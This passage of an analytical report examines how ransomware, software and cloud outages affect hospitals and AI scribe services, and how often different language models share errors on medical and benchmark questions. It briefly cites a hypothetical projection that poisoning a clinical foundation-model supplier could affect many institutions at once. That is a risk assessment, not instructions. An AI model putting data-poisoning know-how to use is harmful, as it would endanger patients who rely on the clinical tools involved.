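Here $A_1$ is the death rate among patients who were in an attacked hospital on the day of the attack, and $A_0$ is the rate among patients whose stays had ended before it. $C_1$ and $C_0$ are the rates for the same two groups at the comparison hospitals. The second bracket is needed because patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home. Without it, the estimate would have included some deaths that the attack did not cause.

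The working paper's figures imply a normal death rate of about 3.5%. If the published study's rate is similar, a rise of 34–38% means roughly one extra death for every 70 to 90 patients in hospital when the attack began. Straw and colleagues report the study's estimate as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over six years, or about one a month. The total for all patients could be higher because many aren't on Medicare.

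The size of the effect is uncertain. The working paper estimated a rise of 20.7% with its main comparison group and 36% when it used hospitals attacked later. The 20.7% estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the patients who died during an attack may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway.

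However, the pattern is consistent with a real effect. In the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, deaths rose by 36–55%. The results hardly changed when McGlave and colleagues excluded the two largest attacks, so no single attack explains them. Imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week, which suggests that doctors treated many patients without the scans they would normally have ordered. Deaths rose much more among Black patients, by 62–73%.

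A shorter outage may be far less deadly. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. A study of the attack found fewer admissions and emergency visits than in a normal period but no difference in deaths, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023). The attack lasted less than a day, and hospitals recovered fairly quickly.

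### Which patients are most at risk

Studies of death rates miss many less severe harms, which a review by Straw and colleagues tries to capture. They searched five databases for research published from 2004 to July 2026 and found 59 studies from 13 countries. They then searched 3,408 health-related Reddit forums and found 779 relevant posts. The studies described 132 distinct harms to patients, and 184 of the posts described others, for a total of 316.

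The review identifies two groups of patients at particular risk. The first group needs treatment within minutes or hours, such as patients with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries. The second relies on digital systems for regular treatment and can deteriorate quickly without it, and includes patients with cancer or diabetes. In one attack on a cancer service, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy fell by 63% at first. Clinicians at some hospitals that lost a cloud-based chemotherapy system had to reconstruct doses from memory.

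The total of 316 is a count of the kinds of harm that people described, not an estimate of how often attacks harm patients, and 40 of the 59 studies were qualitative. Clinicians checked that the Reddit posts were relevant but couldn't confirm that the events had happened. The posts are still useful because some staff said they were afraid to report problems at work.

The review is more useful for linking each harm to the system that failed. Hospitals lost patient records, laboratory results, scanners, radiotherapy machines, fetal monitors, telephones and pagers. They also lost electronic dictation, the system most similar to an ambient scribe. But the deaths and near misses in the review mostly involve missing test results, monitoring, treatment or urgent communication.

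### Effects on neighbouring hospitals

In May 2021, ransomware struck a San Diego health system whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. It lost its electronic records and imaging systems, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff and colleagues studied 19,857 visits to two emergency departments at a neighbouring system that the attackers hadn't touched:

| Measure at the neighbouring system | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
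|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Visits rose by 15%, but the number of people who gave up and left more than doubled, as would be expected in a department close to its limit. Some of the increase may have been part of a wider trend, because the study had no comparison group and daily visits were still almost 10% above their earlier level after the attack ended.

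The neighbouring hospitals continued to scan stroke patients promptly during the attack, even though they diagnosed more than twice as many strokes as before. The median time from arrival to a brain scan was 18 minutes, compared with 19 minutes before the attack.

Cardiac arrest patients may have fared worse. Pham, Loo and colleagues studied two untargeted hospitals next to an attacked health system. According to Straw and colleagues, the study found that among patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%, so the number of patients may have been very small. If so, a few deaths from other causes could explain much of the drop.

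Larger studies suggest that nearby hospitals usually cope with the extra patients. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals lost, with no increase in their own death rates. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) examined disruptive attacks in California from 2014 to 2020. Eight attacks affected 15 hospitals (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2024). Emergency visits and admissions at the attacked hospitals fell by more than 8% in the first week and 16% in the second (Healthcare Dive). Nearby hospitals had up to 7% more emergency visits (Fierce Healthcare, *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*), but no significant change in admissions.

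These results don't necessarily contradict the San Diego findings. A hospital may have enough spare capacity to absorb a 7% increase but not a 15% one, and an average over many attacks and all kinds of patients could hide harm to a small group. The two cases are consistent with the threshold in the earlier banking model, although neither study tested for a threshold.

The distance to other hospitals also matters. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* found that admissions fell by similar amounts at rural hospitals (14.7%) and urban ones (16.9%) in the first week. But according to research cited by Straw and colleagues, the nearest hospital that could still take patients was four to seven times further from an attacked rural hospital than from an urban one. Even if a rural hospital's neighbours have plenty of beds, they might be too far away for a patient having a heart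 attack.

About 4% of US hospitals suffered a ransomware attack from 2016 to 2021, but McGlave and colleagues estimate that the attacks affected one in four hospital markets. In nearly all these cases, some nearby hospitals were working normally, so the reassuring results for neighbouring hospitals don't apply to the failure of a supplier that most of a city's hospitals share.

### What a compromised scribe vendor would expose

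A scribe vendor doesn't process payments or test blood, and clinicians can type their own notes if ransomware stops its service. The rise in deaths at attacked hospitals is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a scribe outage, since those hospitals often lost their records or imaging. A long outage would more likely cause slower clinics, tired staff and missing detail in hurried notes. Hospitals can't bill for many visits until the notes are complete, so a backlog could also delay some income, though far less than Change's failure did.

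An attack on a scribe vendor could do more harm to patients' privacy than the Change attack did. Witty said in May 2024 that UnitedHealth had found no sign that the attackers had taken doctors' charts or full medical histories. A scribe vendor may hold the whole conversation between a patient and a doctor, including remarks about family, drug use or sex that the doctor chose to leave out of the chart. Patients can't change this information after a breach the way they could change a password or bank account number.

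In Finland, an attacker obtained therapy notes from Vastaamo, a psychotherapy company, and blackmailed the patients. Straw and colleagues report that this contributed to one patient's suicide. They also found patients elsewhere who had given up therapy because they feared a breach. A theft from a scribe vendor could have the same effect on patients of many providers, and patients who stop confiding in their doctors may get worse diagnoses.

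The amount at risk depends heavily on how long the vendor keeps its recordings. If a scribe records 25,000 visits a month, about as many as Alberta's scribe handled in August 2026, a thief could find about 6,000 recordings at any one time if the vendor deletes each after a week, or 300,000 if it keeps them for a year. Transcripts and drafts need the same time limit, because a stolen transcript reveals almost as much as the recording.

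Hospitals can reduce this risk through their contracts while keeping the scribe, but they have little control over how many other hospitals use the same vendor.

If a hospital uses a scribe that can write to the EHR, it would need to find out after a break-in whether anyone had changed its notes, and it might have to check records from every day the attacker had access. In the Change attack, the attackers deployed ransomware nine days after breaking in. The clinician who approved a note might be able to spot a false entry soon afterwards, but probably not months later.

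There is little evidence on how far an attacker could corrupt clinical AI itself through a vendor. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) projects that a compromised foundation model supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once, but the scenario is hypothetical.

Hospitals would probably disconnect the scribe as soon as they learned of an attack, just as UnitedHealth disconnected Change. That would be sensible, because typing notes for a few weeks is safer than leaving a suspect connection open. Each hospital would then decide when to reconnect, so the outage would last longer for customers than for the vendor.

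Patients might wait a long time to learn what had happened. Under US privacy law, a vendor has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the providers it serves. The providers are responsible for telling patients, although they can ask the vendor to do it. They would depend on the vendor to identify the patients whose conversations the attackers had taken, which took a long time after the Change attack.

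A specialist scribe vendor would also have much less money than UnitedHealth to spend on a recovery. UnitedHealth's $6.5 billion in advances to providers was about 11 times Menlo's estimate of all US scribe sales in 2025. A smaller company could run out of cash while its customers were disconnected and never restore the service.

An AI scribe is harder to disconnect if it comes from the company that supplies the hospital's EHR. A hospital can disconnect Abridge and keep its records intact, but it can't easily cut off Epic while still using Epic's software. If an attack on an EHR company forced hospitals to disconnect their records as well as their scribes, clinicians would have to write their notes on paper. The closest precedent would be the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service.

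## Measurements of software and cloud outages

Shared software can fail without an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its program for protecting computers from intruders, and Windows machines that installed the update crashed. CrowdStrike corrected it 78 minutes later, too late for the machines that had already crashed. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the crashed machines at one North Carolina health system recovered after a restart, but hundreds needed hands-on repair.

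The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported on the day of the outage that some hospitals noticed little or no effect, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients.

### A scan of 2,232 hospitals

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares the day of the outage with the two weeks before and after it. This was possible because researchers at the University of California, San Diego, were already scanning hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware when CrowdStrike released the update. The data cover 2,232 US hospitals, all in organisations that use Epic's EHR and have at least one public record-system endpoint, an internet address where other software can request patient data.

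Every three hours, the researchers counted how many of each hospital's internet addresses responded. They recorded downtime if the count fell at least two standard deviations below the hospital's average for the previous two weeks. They also checked the record-system endpoints every two and a half hours and recorded downtime from a failed check until the next successful one.

Address scans and endpoint checks detected disruption at 759 hospitals (34.0%). The scans alone identified 460, the endpoint checks alone identified 206, and both methods identified the other 93.

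The endpoint results are more convincing because they can be compared with other days. Endpoints failed an average of 6 times a day before the update, 128 times on the day itself and 10.5 times a day afterwards. The published results give no such comparison for the address scans, and some of the outages those scans flagged were probably false alarms. If the counts were normally distributed, about 2.3% of ordinary scans would fall below the threshold. That would be about 50 of the 2,232 hospitals in each round, too few to explain the 553 that the scans identified but enough to make the total uncertain.

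The median endpoint downtime was 5.1 hours, but this figure covers only 52 organisations, which run 299 hospitals. It is also imprecise because an endpoint that failed two checks in a row would count as down for about 5 hours, although the real outage could have lasted from 2.5 to 7.5 hours.

Tully and colleagues also report that 321 "services" recovered within 6 hours and 43 were down for more than 48 hours. These are probably counts of hospitals, because the reported percentages (58.1% and 7.8%) are correct if the total is the 553 hospitals from the address scans. Each hospital was counted as down until its last network recovered, so one unimportant server could put a hospital in the 48-hour group.

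Four researchers then tried to identify what 1,098 disrupted services did, partly by visiting their web addresses and reading the page code:

| Category | Services | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 (21.8%) | Staff access to records, fetal monitoring, medical images |
| Relevant to operations | 169 (15.4%) | Staff schedules, printers, bill payment |
| Relevant to research | 58 (5.3%) | Clinical trial databases |
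| Not relevant or unknown | 631 (57.5%) | Donation pages, test systems |

The categories add up to 1,097, one short of the total. More importantly, the last category combines services that don't matter to patients with services that the researchers couldn't identify, so the number of patient-facing services could be much higher than 239. But the patient-facing category is also broad, since it includes both fetal monitors and web pages with advice for expectant mothers.

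The study is good evidence that one faulty update disrupted hundreds of hospitals at once and that most of them recovered within hours. It doesn't establish a national rate, because fewer than half of US hospitals use Epic and the others may have used Falcon at a different rate. It also has no data on patients, so it can't show whether anyone died or received worse treatment.

Services in the cloud or behind firewalls are harder to scan, which is a serious gap for clinical AI. An AI scribe could stop working at every hospital in the study without changing how many of the hospitals' own addresses responded to scans.

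CrowdStrike called the analysis "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). It objected that the researchers hadn't asked the hospitals whether they used Windows and Falcon, or whether the failed responses were really downtime. These are fair objections to blaming CrowdStrike for a particular hospital's problems, but they are much weaker against the overall finding, because it is hard to think of another reason for endpoint failures to rise twentyfold that day.

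### One health system from the inside

Dennis and colleagues describe the same day at ECU Health, a rural system with nine hospitals. It had about 14,500 devices and recorded 8,647 crashes. Staff at crashed computers couldn't open the EHR, but the EHR kept running, so a check of its endpoint might have found nothing wrong.

Luck reduced the disruption at ECU Health. The faulty update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the EHR and some of the servers that deliver it weren't in use. ECU Health had also recently given phones to clinical staff. The update affected only Windows computers, and many of the phones kept working, so nurses could continue to give medication when the nearest workstation was down. This is a practical benefit of a backup that doesn't share the main system's software.

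Technicians repaired 729 devices by hand, and most devices were working again within 24 hours. Dennis and colleagues say that operations continued as usual, but they worked for ECU Health and their article doesn't measure patient outcomes. They also acknowledge that about two hours passed between the first crash reports and the call to the IT executive on duty.

### Cloud and model outages since October 2025

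When a cloud service fails, its customers can't repair it themselves. The two largest recent examples came nine days apart.

AWS lost part of its Northern Virginia region for about 14.5 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. The cause was a fault in the software that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the company ran this software in three locations for reliability. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list during a routine clean-up. This left no addresses, so other systems could no longer find the database.

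AWS restored the database in less than three hours, but by then a backlog had overwhelmed the system that starts new virtual servers, and engineers had no established procedure for recovering it. Servers already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones for most of the day.

In Britain, the outage began shortly before 8 a.m. on a Monday. An anonymous digital chief at one hospital trust said ten or more NHS sites that relied on Oracle's software were following downtime procedures that morning, but thought Oracle's systems might not be the only cause. Some trusts went back to paper, and staff would later have to enter the data by hand (Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025)). NHS England said national services were unaffected.

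Oracle advertises that its EHR runs on its own cloud, but the digital chief said that the company was still moving some services off AWS. If that is right, the outage exposed a dependence on AWS that Oracle's advertising had obscured.

Tufts Medicine in Boston and Baptist Memorial in Memphis both run Epic on AWS, but during the AWS outage Tufts had slow systems and minor delays in laboratory results, while Baptist Memorial had no disruption (Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected*). The two may have used different regions or had different backups. Because not every hospital on AWS was disrupted, a list of AWS customers would have overstated how many hospitals the outage affected.

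Smaller medical practices had problems too. AdvancedMD's *AWS Outage Impacting EHR, Patient Portal, eRx & Third-party Vendors* (2025) reported trouble with logins, the patient portal and electronic prescribing. AdvancedMD blamed some of this on its own suppliers. The incident lasted just over six hours, according to Pingoru's *AdvancedMD incident* (2025), which draws on the company's status notices.

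Azure Front Door, the network that directs traffic to Microsoft's Azure services, failed for about eight hours on 29 October 2025. UW–Madison's *Azure Portal Access Issues* (2025) quotes Microsoft's start and end times. An incompatible configuration had spread worldwide, and Microsoft afterwards temporarily blocked configuration changes while it added safeguards.

This outage affected several healthcare products at once. Patients had trouble logging in to MyChart, Epic's patient portal (Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft cloud outage affects MyChart*). Some users of Dragon Medical One, Microsoft's dictation software, couldn't log in, and Microsoft told them to follow their downtime procedures (Pingoru's *Nuance Dragon Medical DE incident* (2025)). A Microsoft service that alerts clinicians to findings needing action lost some texts, pages, calls and emails for up to seven hours (Pingoru's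 *Nuance PowerShare incident* (2025)).

Most of the later outages have no documented effect on health care. The Azure entries below come from Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026):

| Outage | Date in 2026 | Length | Documented effect on health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, West US power failure | 7–8 February | 20.4 hours | None known |
| Azure OpenAI, GPT-5.2 in seven regions (Microsoft) | 9–10 March | 20.2 hours | None known |
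| OpenAI's own service for developers (OpenAI) | 1 May | 1.2 hours | None known |
| Azure OpenAI, several regions (Microsoft) | 29 May | 7.4 hours | None known |
| Network of OCHIN, which hosts Epic for other organisations (WesternU) | 4–5 August | Over 22 hours | Slow EHR |
| Azure network gateways (Microsoft) | 30 September–1 October | 5.75 hours | None known |

The lack of documented effects is weak evidence that there were none. Tully and colleagues knew of no organisation that could monitor the availability of US healthcare technology in near real time, so a brief disruption could easily go unrecorded.

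EHR companies also have frequent outages of their own. Practice Fusion has had 34 since April 2025, totalling about 179 hours (Pingoru's *Practice Fusion Outage History*), or just over five hours each on average. On 10 February 2026, a partial outage at ModMed, another EHR company, ended only after its infrastructure provider had recovered (ModMed's *All Services* (2026)).

### What scribe vendors have reported

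The clearest case of a fault at a model supplier stopping an AI scribe came on 12 February 2026, when a change to Azure OpenAI disrupted note generation in Dragon Copilot and its predecessor, DAX Copilot. The fault affected all the model regions that the two products used. Pingoru's *Nuance incident* (2026) preserves Microsoft's updates.

Microsoft opened its notice at 8:30 a.m. US Eastern time, and new notes were back to normal by 5:12 p.m., so the disruption lasted about a working day. Microsoft had to reprocess the visits that clinicians recorded in the meantime, and had finished about 90% of them by the next morning. It described the Azure OpenAI fault as a global outage, so competing scribes may also have been affected, but the notice covers only Microsoft's products.

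If an outage of that size happened once a year, it would affect about one working day in 250, which would make $p$ about 0.4% in the earlier calculations.

A failure at a model supplier doesn't always stop the AI scribes that use the supplier's models. Azure OpenAI had errors in several regions on 29 May, but IsDown's *Nuance Dragon Medical Outage History* has no entry for Dragon Copilot that day. Dragon Copilot may have used other regions or retried failed requests until they worked.

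IsDown, which, like Pingoru, tracks status pages, lists 15 outages across Microsoft's Dragon products in the 12 months to June 2026. They ranged from a five-minute delay to 20 days of intermittent crashes and recording failures in a mobile app. A few, such as a faulty menu for administrators, had little to do with patients.

Shorter problems were common. In January 2026, Microsoft posted notices of possible delays to notes on the 15th (Pingoru), 16th (Pingoru), 19th (Pingoru) and 20th (Pingoru), and each lasted between one and three and a half hours. Other vendors reported similar faults:

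| Scribe | Start date | Problem | Length | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidi (IsDown) | 5 February 2025 | Notes failed, but recording should have continued | 31 minutes | Model providers |
| Heidi (IsDown) | 24 March 2025 | Transcription and notes disrupted | About 8 hours | Not known |
| Upheal (IsDown) | 14 July 2025 | Degraded note generation | About 1 hour | Outside supplier |
| Accurx (IsDown) | 8 December 2025 | Notes took an extra 30 seconds or more | 2 days | Azure |
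| Healthie (Pingoru) | 9 February 2026 | A small percentage of sessions produced no note | 10 days | Mainly the connection to Zoom |
| Accurx (IsDown) | 8 June 2026 | Most notes took over 50 seconds | About 6 hours | Under investigation |
| Noa Notes (IsDown) | 21 August 2026 | Slow notes in South America | About 3 hours | Not known |

These records can't show which scribe is most reliable, because a vendor that reports every small fault will look less reliable than one that reports few. The records are also incomplete. IsDown's *Heidi Health Outage History* lists no outage after March 2025, but Semble, whose software connects to Heidi, reported a fault at Heidi on 7 April 2026 (IsDown, *Heidi Service Issue Affecting Integration*, 2026).

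The time a notice stays open can also be misleading. Microsoft's February notice stayed open for almost five days, although new notes were back to normal on the first day. OpenAI had at least one open incident affecting its service for developers during 54% of the hours in June 2026 and 1% in August (Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History*). Those figures include incidents of any severity, so they don't mean the service was down for half of June.

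A vendor can prepare a backup, as Nabla did for its scribe. When the connection between its cloud machines and Azure's speech recognition failed, Nabla switched to a version of the scribe that didn't use Azure. The backup didn't work if the user had set a second language, and it handled only visits mainly in English or French, so clinics still couldn't use the scribe for visits in Spanish.

### Whether clinicians can type the notes instead

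A scribe outage is arguably minor, because clinicians wrote their own notes before they had scribes and can do so again for a day. The patient's record, the laboratory and the pharmacy are still available. Most of the reported faults lasted hours and caused delays, and none of the notices describes harm to a patient.

For an ordinary clinic visit, this argument is mostly right. If the scribe has saved the recording, the clinician may not even need to type. Accurx kept its transcripts available during the December slowdown so users could generate their notes later, and Microsoft reprocessed the visits from 12 February.

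In early June, some appointments on Healthie's platform produced no transcript or scribe note because Healthie had sent Zoom too many requests, which can stop transcription from starting (Healthie). A clinician who discovers this after the patient has left has to write the note from memory, and one who discovers it only at the end of the day may have to remember 20 conversations. A clear warning at the start of the visit would solve most of this problem, because the clinician could take notes as the patient talked.

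Dictation is the most obvious substitute for an AI scribe, but it may fail at the same time. The Azure outage in October 2025 also disrupted Microsoft's dictation software, so a hospital that planned to use Dragon Medical One as its backup for Dragon Copilot could have lost both. Typing avoids this problem as long as the EHR and the computers work.

When major clinical systems fail, clinicians may have to fall back on paper. Tully and colleagues cite research linking downtime procedures to a higher risk of medical error and report that hospitals are often poorly prepared for them. They also acknowledge a lack of general evidence on how downtime affects patients' health. This research concerns outages that can leave staff unable to see test results or send electronic orders, so it provides little evidence about clinicians who have lost only their AI scribe.

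### Practice and time

Typing notes could become a worse substitute for an AI scribe during outages as doctors get less practice. A doctor who wrote notes for ten years is unlikely to forget how after a few months with a scribe. But one who trained with a scribe may never have learned to take notes while examining and listening to a patient, and will probably be slower and leave more out. Hospitals could limit this by occasionally having clinicians work without the scribe, as they might rehearse other downtime procedures.

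An outage could affect the day's schedule sooner. Suppose that a doctor sees 20 patients a day and that a scribe saves 5 minutes per visit, or 100 minutes in total. If the clinic keeps the same schedule, an outage only returns the doctor to the old working day. But if the clinic uses 80 of those minutes to add four visits, an outage leaves the doctor with 24 notes to write without help. That takes an extra 120 minutes, and only 20 are free, so the day runs 100 minutes over.

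These numbers are invented, but the pressure they illustrate is plausible, especially at the hospitals with the most patients per employee, where the Emory study found the highest scribe adoption.

A clinic that runs 100 minutes late can cancel the last few appointments or ask the doctor to finish the notes that evening. An emergency department has no appointments to cancel, so slower notes could lengthen waits, and the doctor on the next shift might have to treat patients whose notes are still missing.

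### Uses that could put patients at risk

On 2 June 2026, a fault in a US data centre delayed some of Dragon Copilot's notes and created a backlog of orders, according to IsDown. Microsoft cleared the backlog after about two hours. A late order can matter within minutes, while a late note after a routine check-up rarely matters because nobody may need to read it for weeks.

A two-hour delay would not matter for a routine cholesterol test, but it could be dangerous for a patient who needs antibiotics for sepsis. Clinicians can still enter orders directly in the EHR, so the main danger is that they won't notice the failure. A doctor who says an order aloud and moves on to the next patient may assume that the order is ready to approve. Hospitals could reduce this risk by requiring clinicians to enter urgent orders themselves, even when the scribe is working.

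Delays could also matter on hospital wards. In June 2026, Ambience announced a tool that fills in nurses' flowsheets from speech (Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden*). Flowsheets are charts of repeated measurements such as blood pressure and fluid intake. Other staff use these numbers during the same shift, and a missing entry could hide that a patient is getting worse. If the tool fails, nurses can type the numbers or write them on paper, but a doctor checking the chart from another floor wouldn't see the paper.

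Decision support is harder to replace if clinicians rely on it to warn them. A doctor who gets no answer from a failed question-answering tool can look elsewhere, but when an automatic drug-interaction warning fails, the doctor sees the same screen as when the prescription is safe. Typing cannot replace that warning, and the doctor may not realize it is missing.

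## Experiments on whether different models make the same errors

A doctor who doubts an AI tool's answer can ask a second tool the same question. This helps less the more often the two models fail on the same cases. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one case in 400. If they always fail together, both are wrong on one case in 20, and the second tool corrects none of the first one's errors.

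### Counting shared errors

Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China’s National Medical Licensing Examination*, gave two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek the same 11,400 exam questions. R1 got 999 wrong and V3 got 1,014 wrong. If their errors were independent, the number of questions that both got wrong would be about

$$11{,}400\times\frac{999}{11{,}400}\times\frac{1{,}014}{11{,}400}\approx 89$$

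The actual number was 715, eight times as many:

| Result | Observed | Expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 715 | 89 |
| Only R1 wrong | 284 | 910 |
| Only V3 wrong | 299 | 925 |
| Both right | 10,102 | 9,476 |

V3 had the right answer to only 284 of the 999 questions that R1 got wrong. The overlap can also be expressed as a correlation, like the one between hospitals' failures in the earlier calculations:

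$$r=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}\approx 0.68$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' error rates and $p_{12}$ is the share of questions that both got wrong.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so a large overlap in their errors is unsurprising. Models from different companies may well share fewer errors.

The table also doesn't show whether the models chose the same wrong answer. A doctor can tell something is wrong when the models' answers differ, but a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. Researchers therefore often measure how frequently two models agree when both are wrong.

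### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison of this kind. They used two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to multiple-choice questions, one from the AI platform Hugging Face and the other, HELM, from Stanford University. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared some of these ratings with ratings they made themselves.

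| Dataset | Models | Items | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The random figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random wrong answers would.

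Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models more alike. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture (the basic design of the model) raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a much larger effect. They estimated that two HELM models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate is about 74%, even if they come from different companies.

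On HELM, a Google model and a model from the AI company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Agreement that close suggests a common origin, which a buyer would have missed by comparing the two companies' brochures.

These results are from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the models in today's clinical products. But newer models are much more accurate, and higher accuracy was linked to more shared errors, so there is reason to doubt that the problem has gone away.

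Hospitals should not necessarily choose worse models for the sake of variety. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers made the best hires when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. For example, if two clinical models are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases and exactly one is wrong on 18%. If two better models are each wrong on 5% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, both are wrong on 3.6% and exactly one is wrong on about 3%. A clinician has to settle each disagreement, so the weaker pair is safer only if clinicians have the time to do this and usually choose correctly.

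Shared errors also make it risky to use one AI model to check another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because the key counted their shared mistakes as correct. The overstatement was largest for models from the same company. A vendor that uses one language model to check another's notes could likewise miss errors that both models make.

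### Forecasts from three developers

Multiple-choice questions limit the ways a model can be wrong. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, instead asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events. The events came from questions on the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

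The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. With an average correlation of 0.77, averaging all three models' forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones would. (Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.)

Spiro warns that the models may have learned some outcomes during training, since the events go back to 2019. To test this, Spiro flagged the 154 questions (27.1%) that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the result. The test can't detect a question whose answer only one model had learned, but that would tend to make that model's errors less like the others'.

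The bigger weakness is that every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half of all events happen, and two forecasters make unrelated guesses with a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.25^2}=0.8$$

The first 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. These forecasters share no bias, yet their errors are more correlated than those of the average pair in Spiro's study. The models weren't guessing blindly, but on the 414 questions Spiro hadn't flagged, two of them did barely better than a forecaster who always predicts 50%.

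There is better evidence that the models err in the same direction. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also found that the models' biases on five topics resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models learned them from people, though five topics are too few to be sure.

### How the baseline changes the result

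The forecasting example is one case of a general objection that Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Whether models seem to agree too often depends on the expected level of agreement, which the researcher chooses. Garg also worked on the 2025 leaderboard study, whose data Jo and colleagues reanalysed.

Their main addition was question difficulty. Two unrelated students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam, and nobody would accuse them of copying. Jo and colleagues used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

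$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. With difficulty included, most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The DeepSeek results can change just as much. Both models did worse on recent exams, so comparing them year by year raises the expected number of joint errors a little. Now suppose, as an invented example, that 1,200 of the questions are hard and the rest are easy. R1 gets 921 of the hard ones wrong and V3 gets 931 wrong, while each fails fewer than 1% of the easy ones. If their errors are independent within each group, the expected number of joint errors is 715, exactly what Liao and colleagues observed:

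| Baseline | Expected joint errors | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|
| All questions equally hard | 89 | 8.0 |
| Difficulty varies by exam year | 100 | 7.2 |
| 1,200 hard questions and 10,200 easy ones | 715 | 1.0 |

But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide shared errors. Researchers usually judge difficulty by how many models get a question wrong, so a mistake that all models learned from the same source makes the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the models' errors looked unrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

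They couldn't determine whether the HELM models share errors for reasons other than question difficulty. They concluded that some of the Hugging Face models do, because the clusters those models formed matched developers and model families better than subjects such as mathematics.

Both DeepSeek models failed the same 715 questions, so a second opinion from V3 would not have supplied the right answer to any of them. Why both models failed makes little difference to a patient, but it matters more to a hospital deciding what to do next. If the cases are hard for every model, buying from another developer won't help, and the hospital needs a specialist or another test. If the models learned the same mistake from the same data, a model with different training might catch it.

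### Several models on medical questions

Newer models from competing companies can make identical medical mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in February 2026 on 100 questions, each asked in English and Turkish. Of the 1,000 answers, 23 were wrong. Five questions were answered incorrectly more than once, and the wrong answers to each of these questions were identical.

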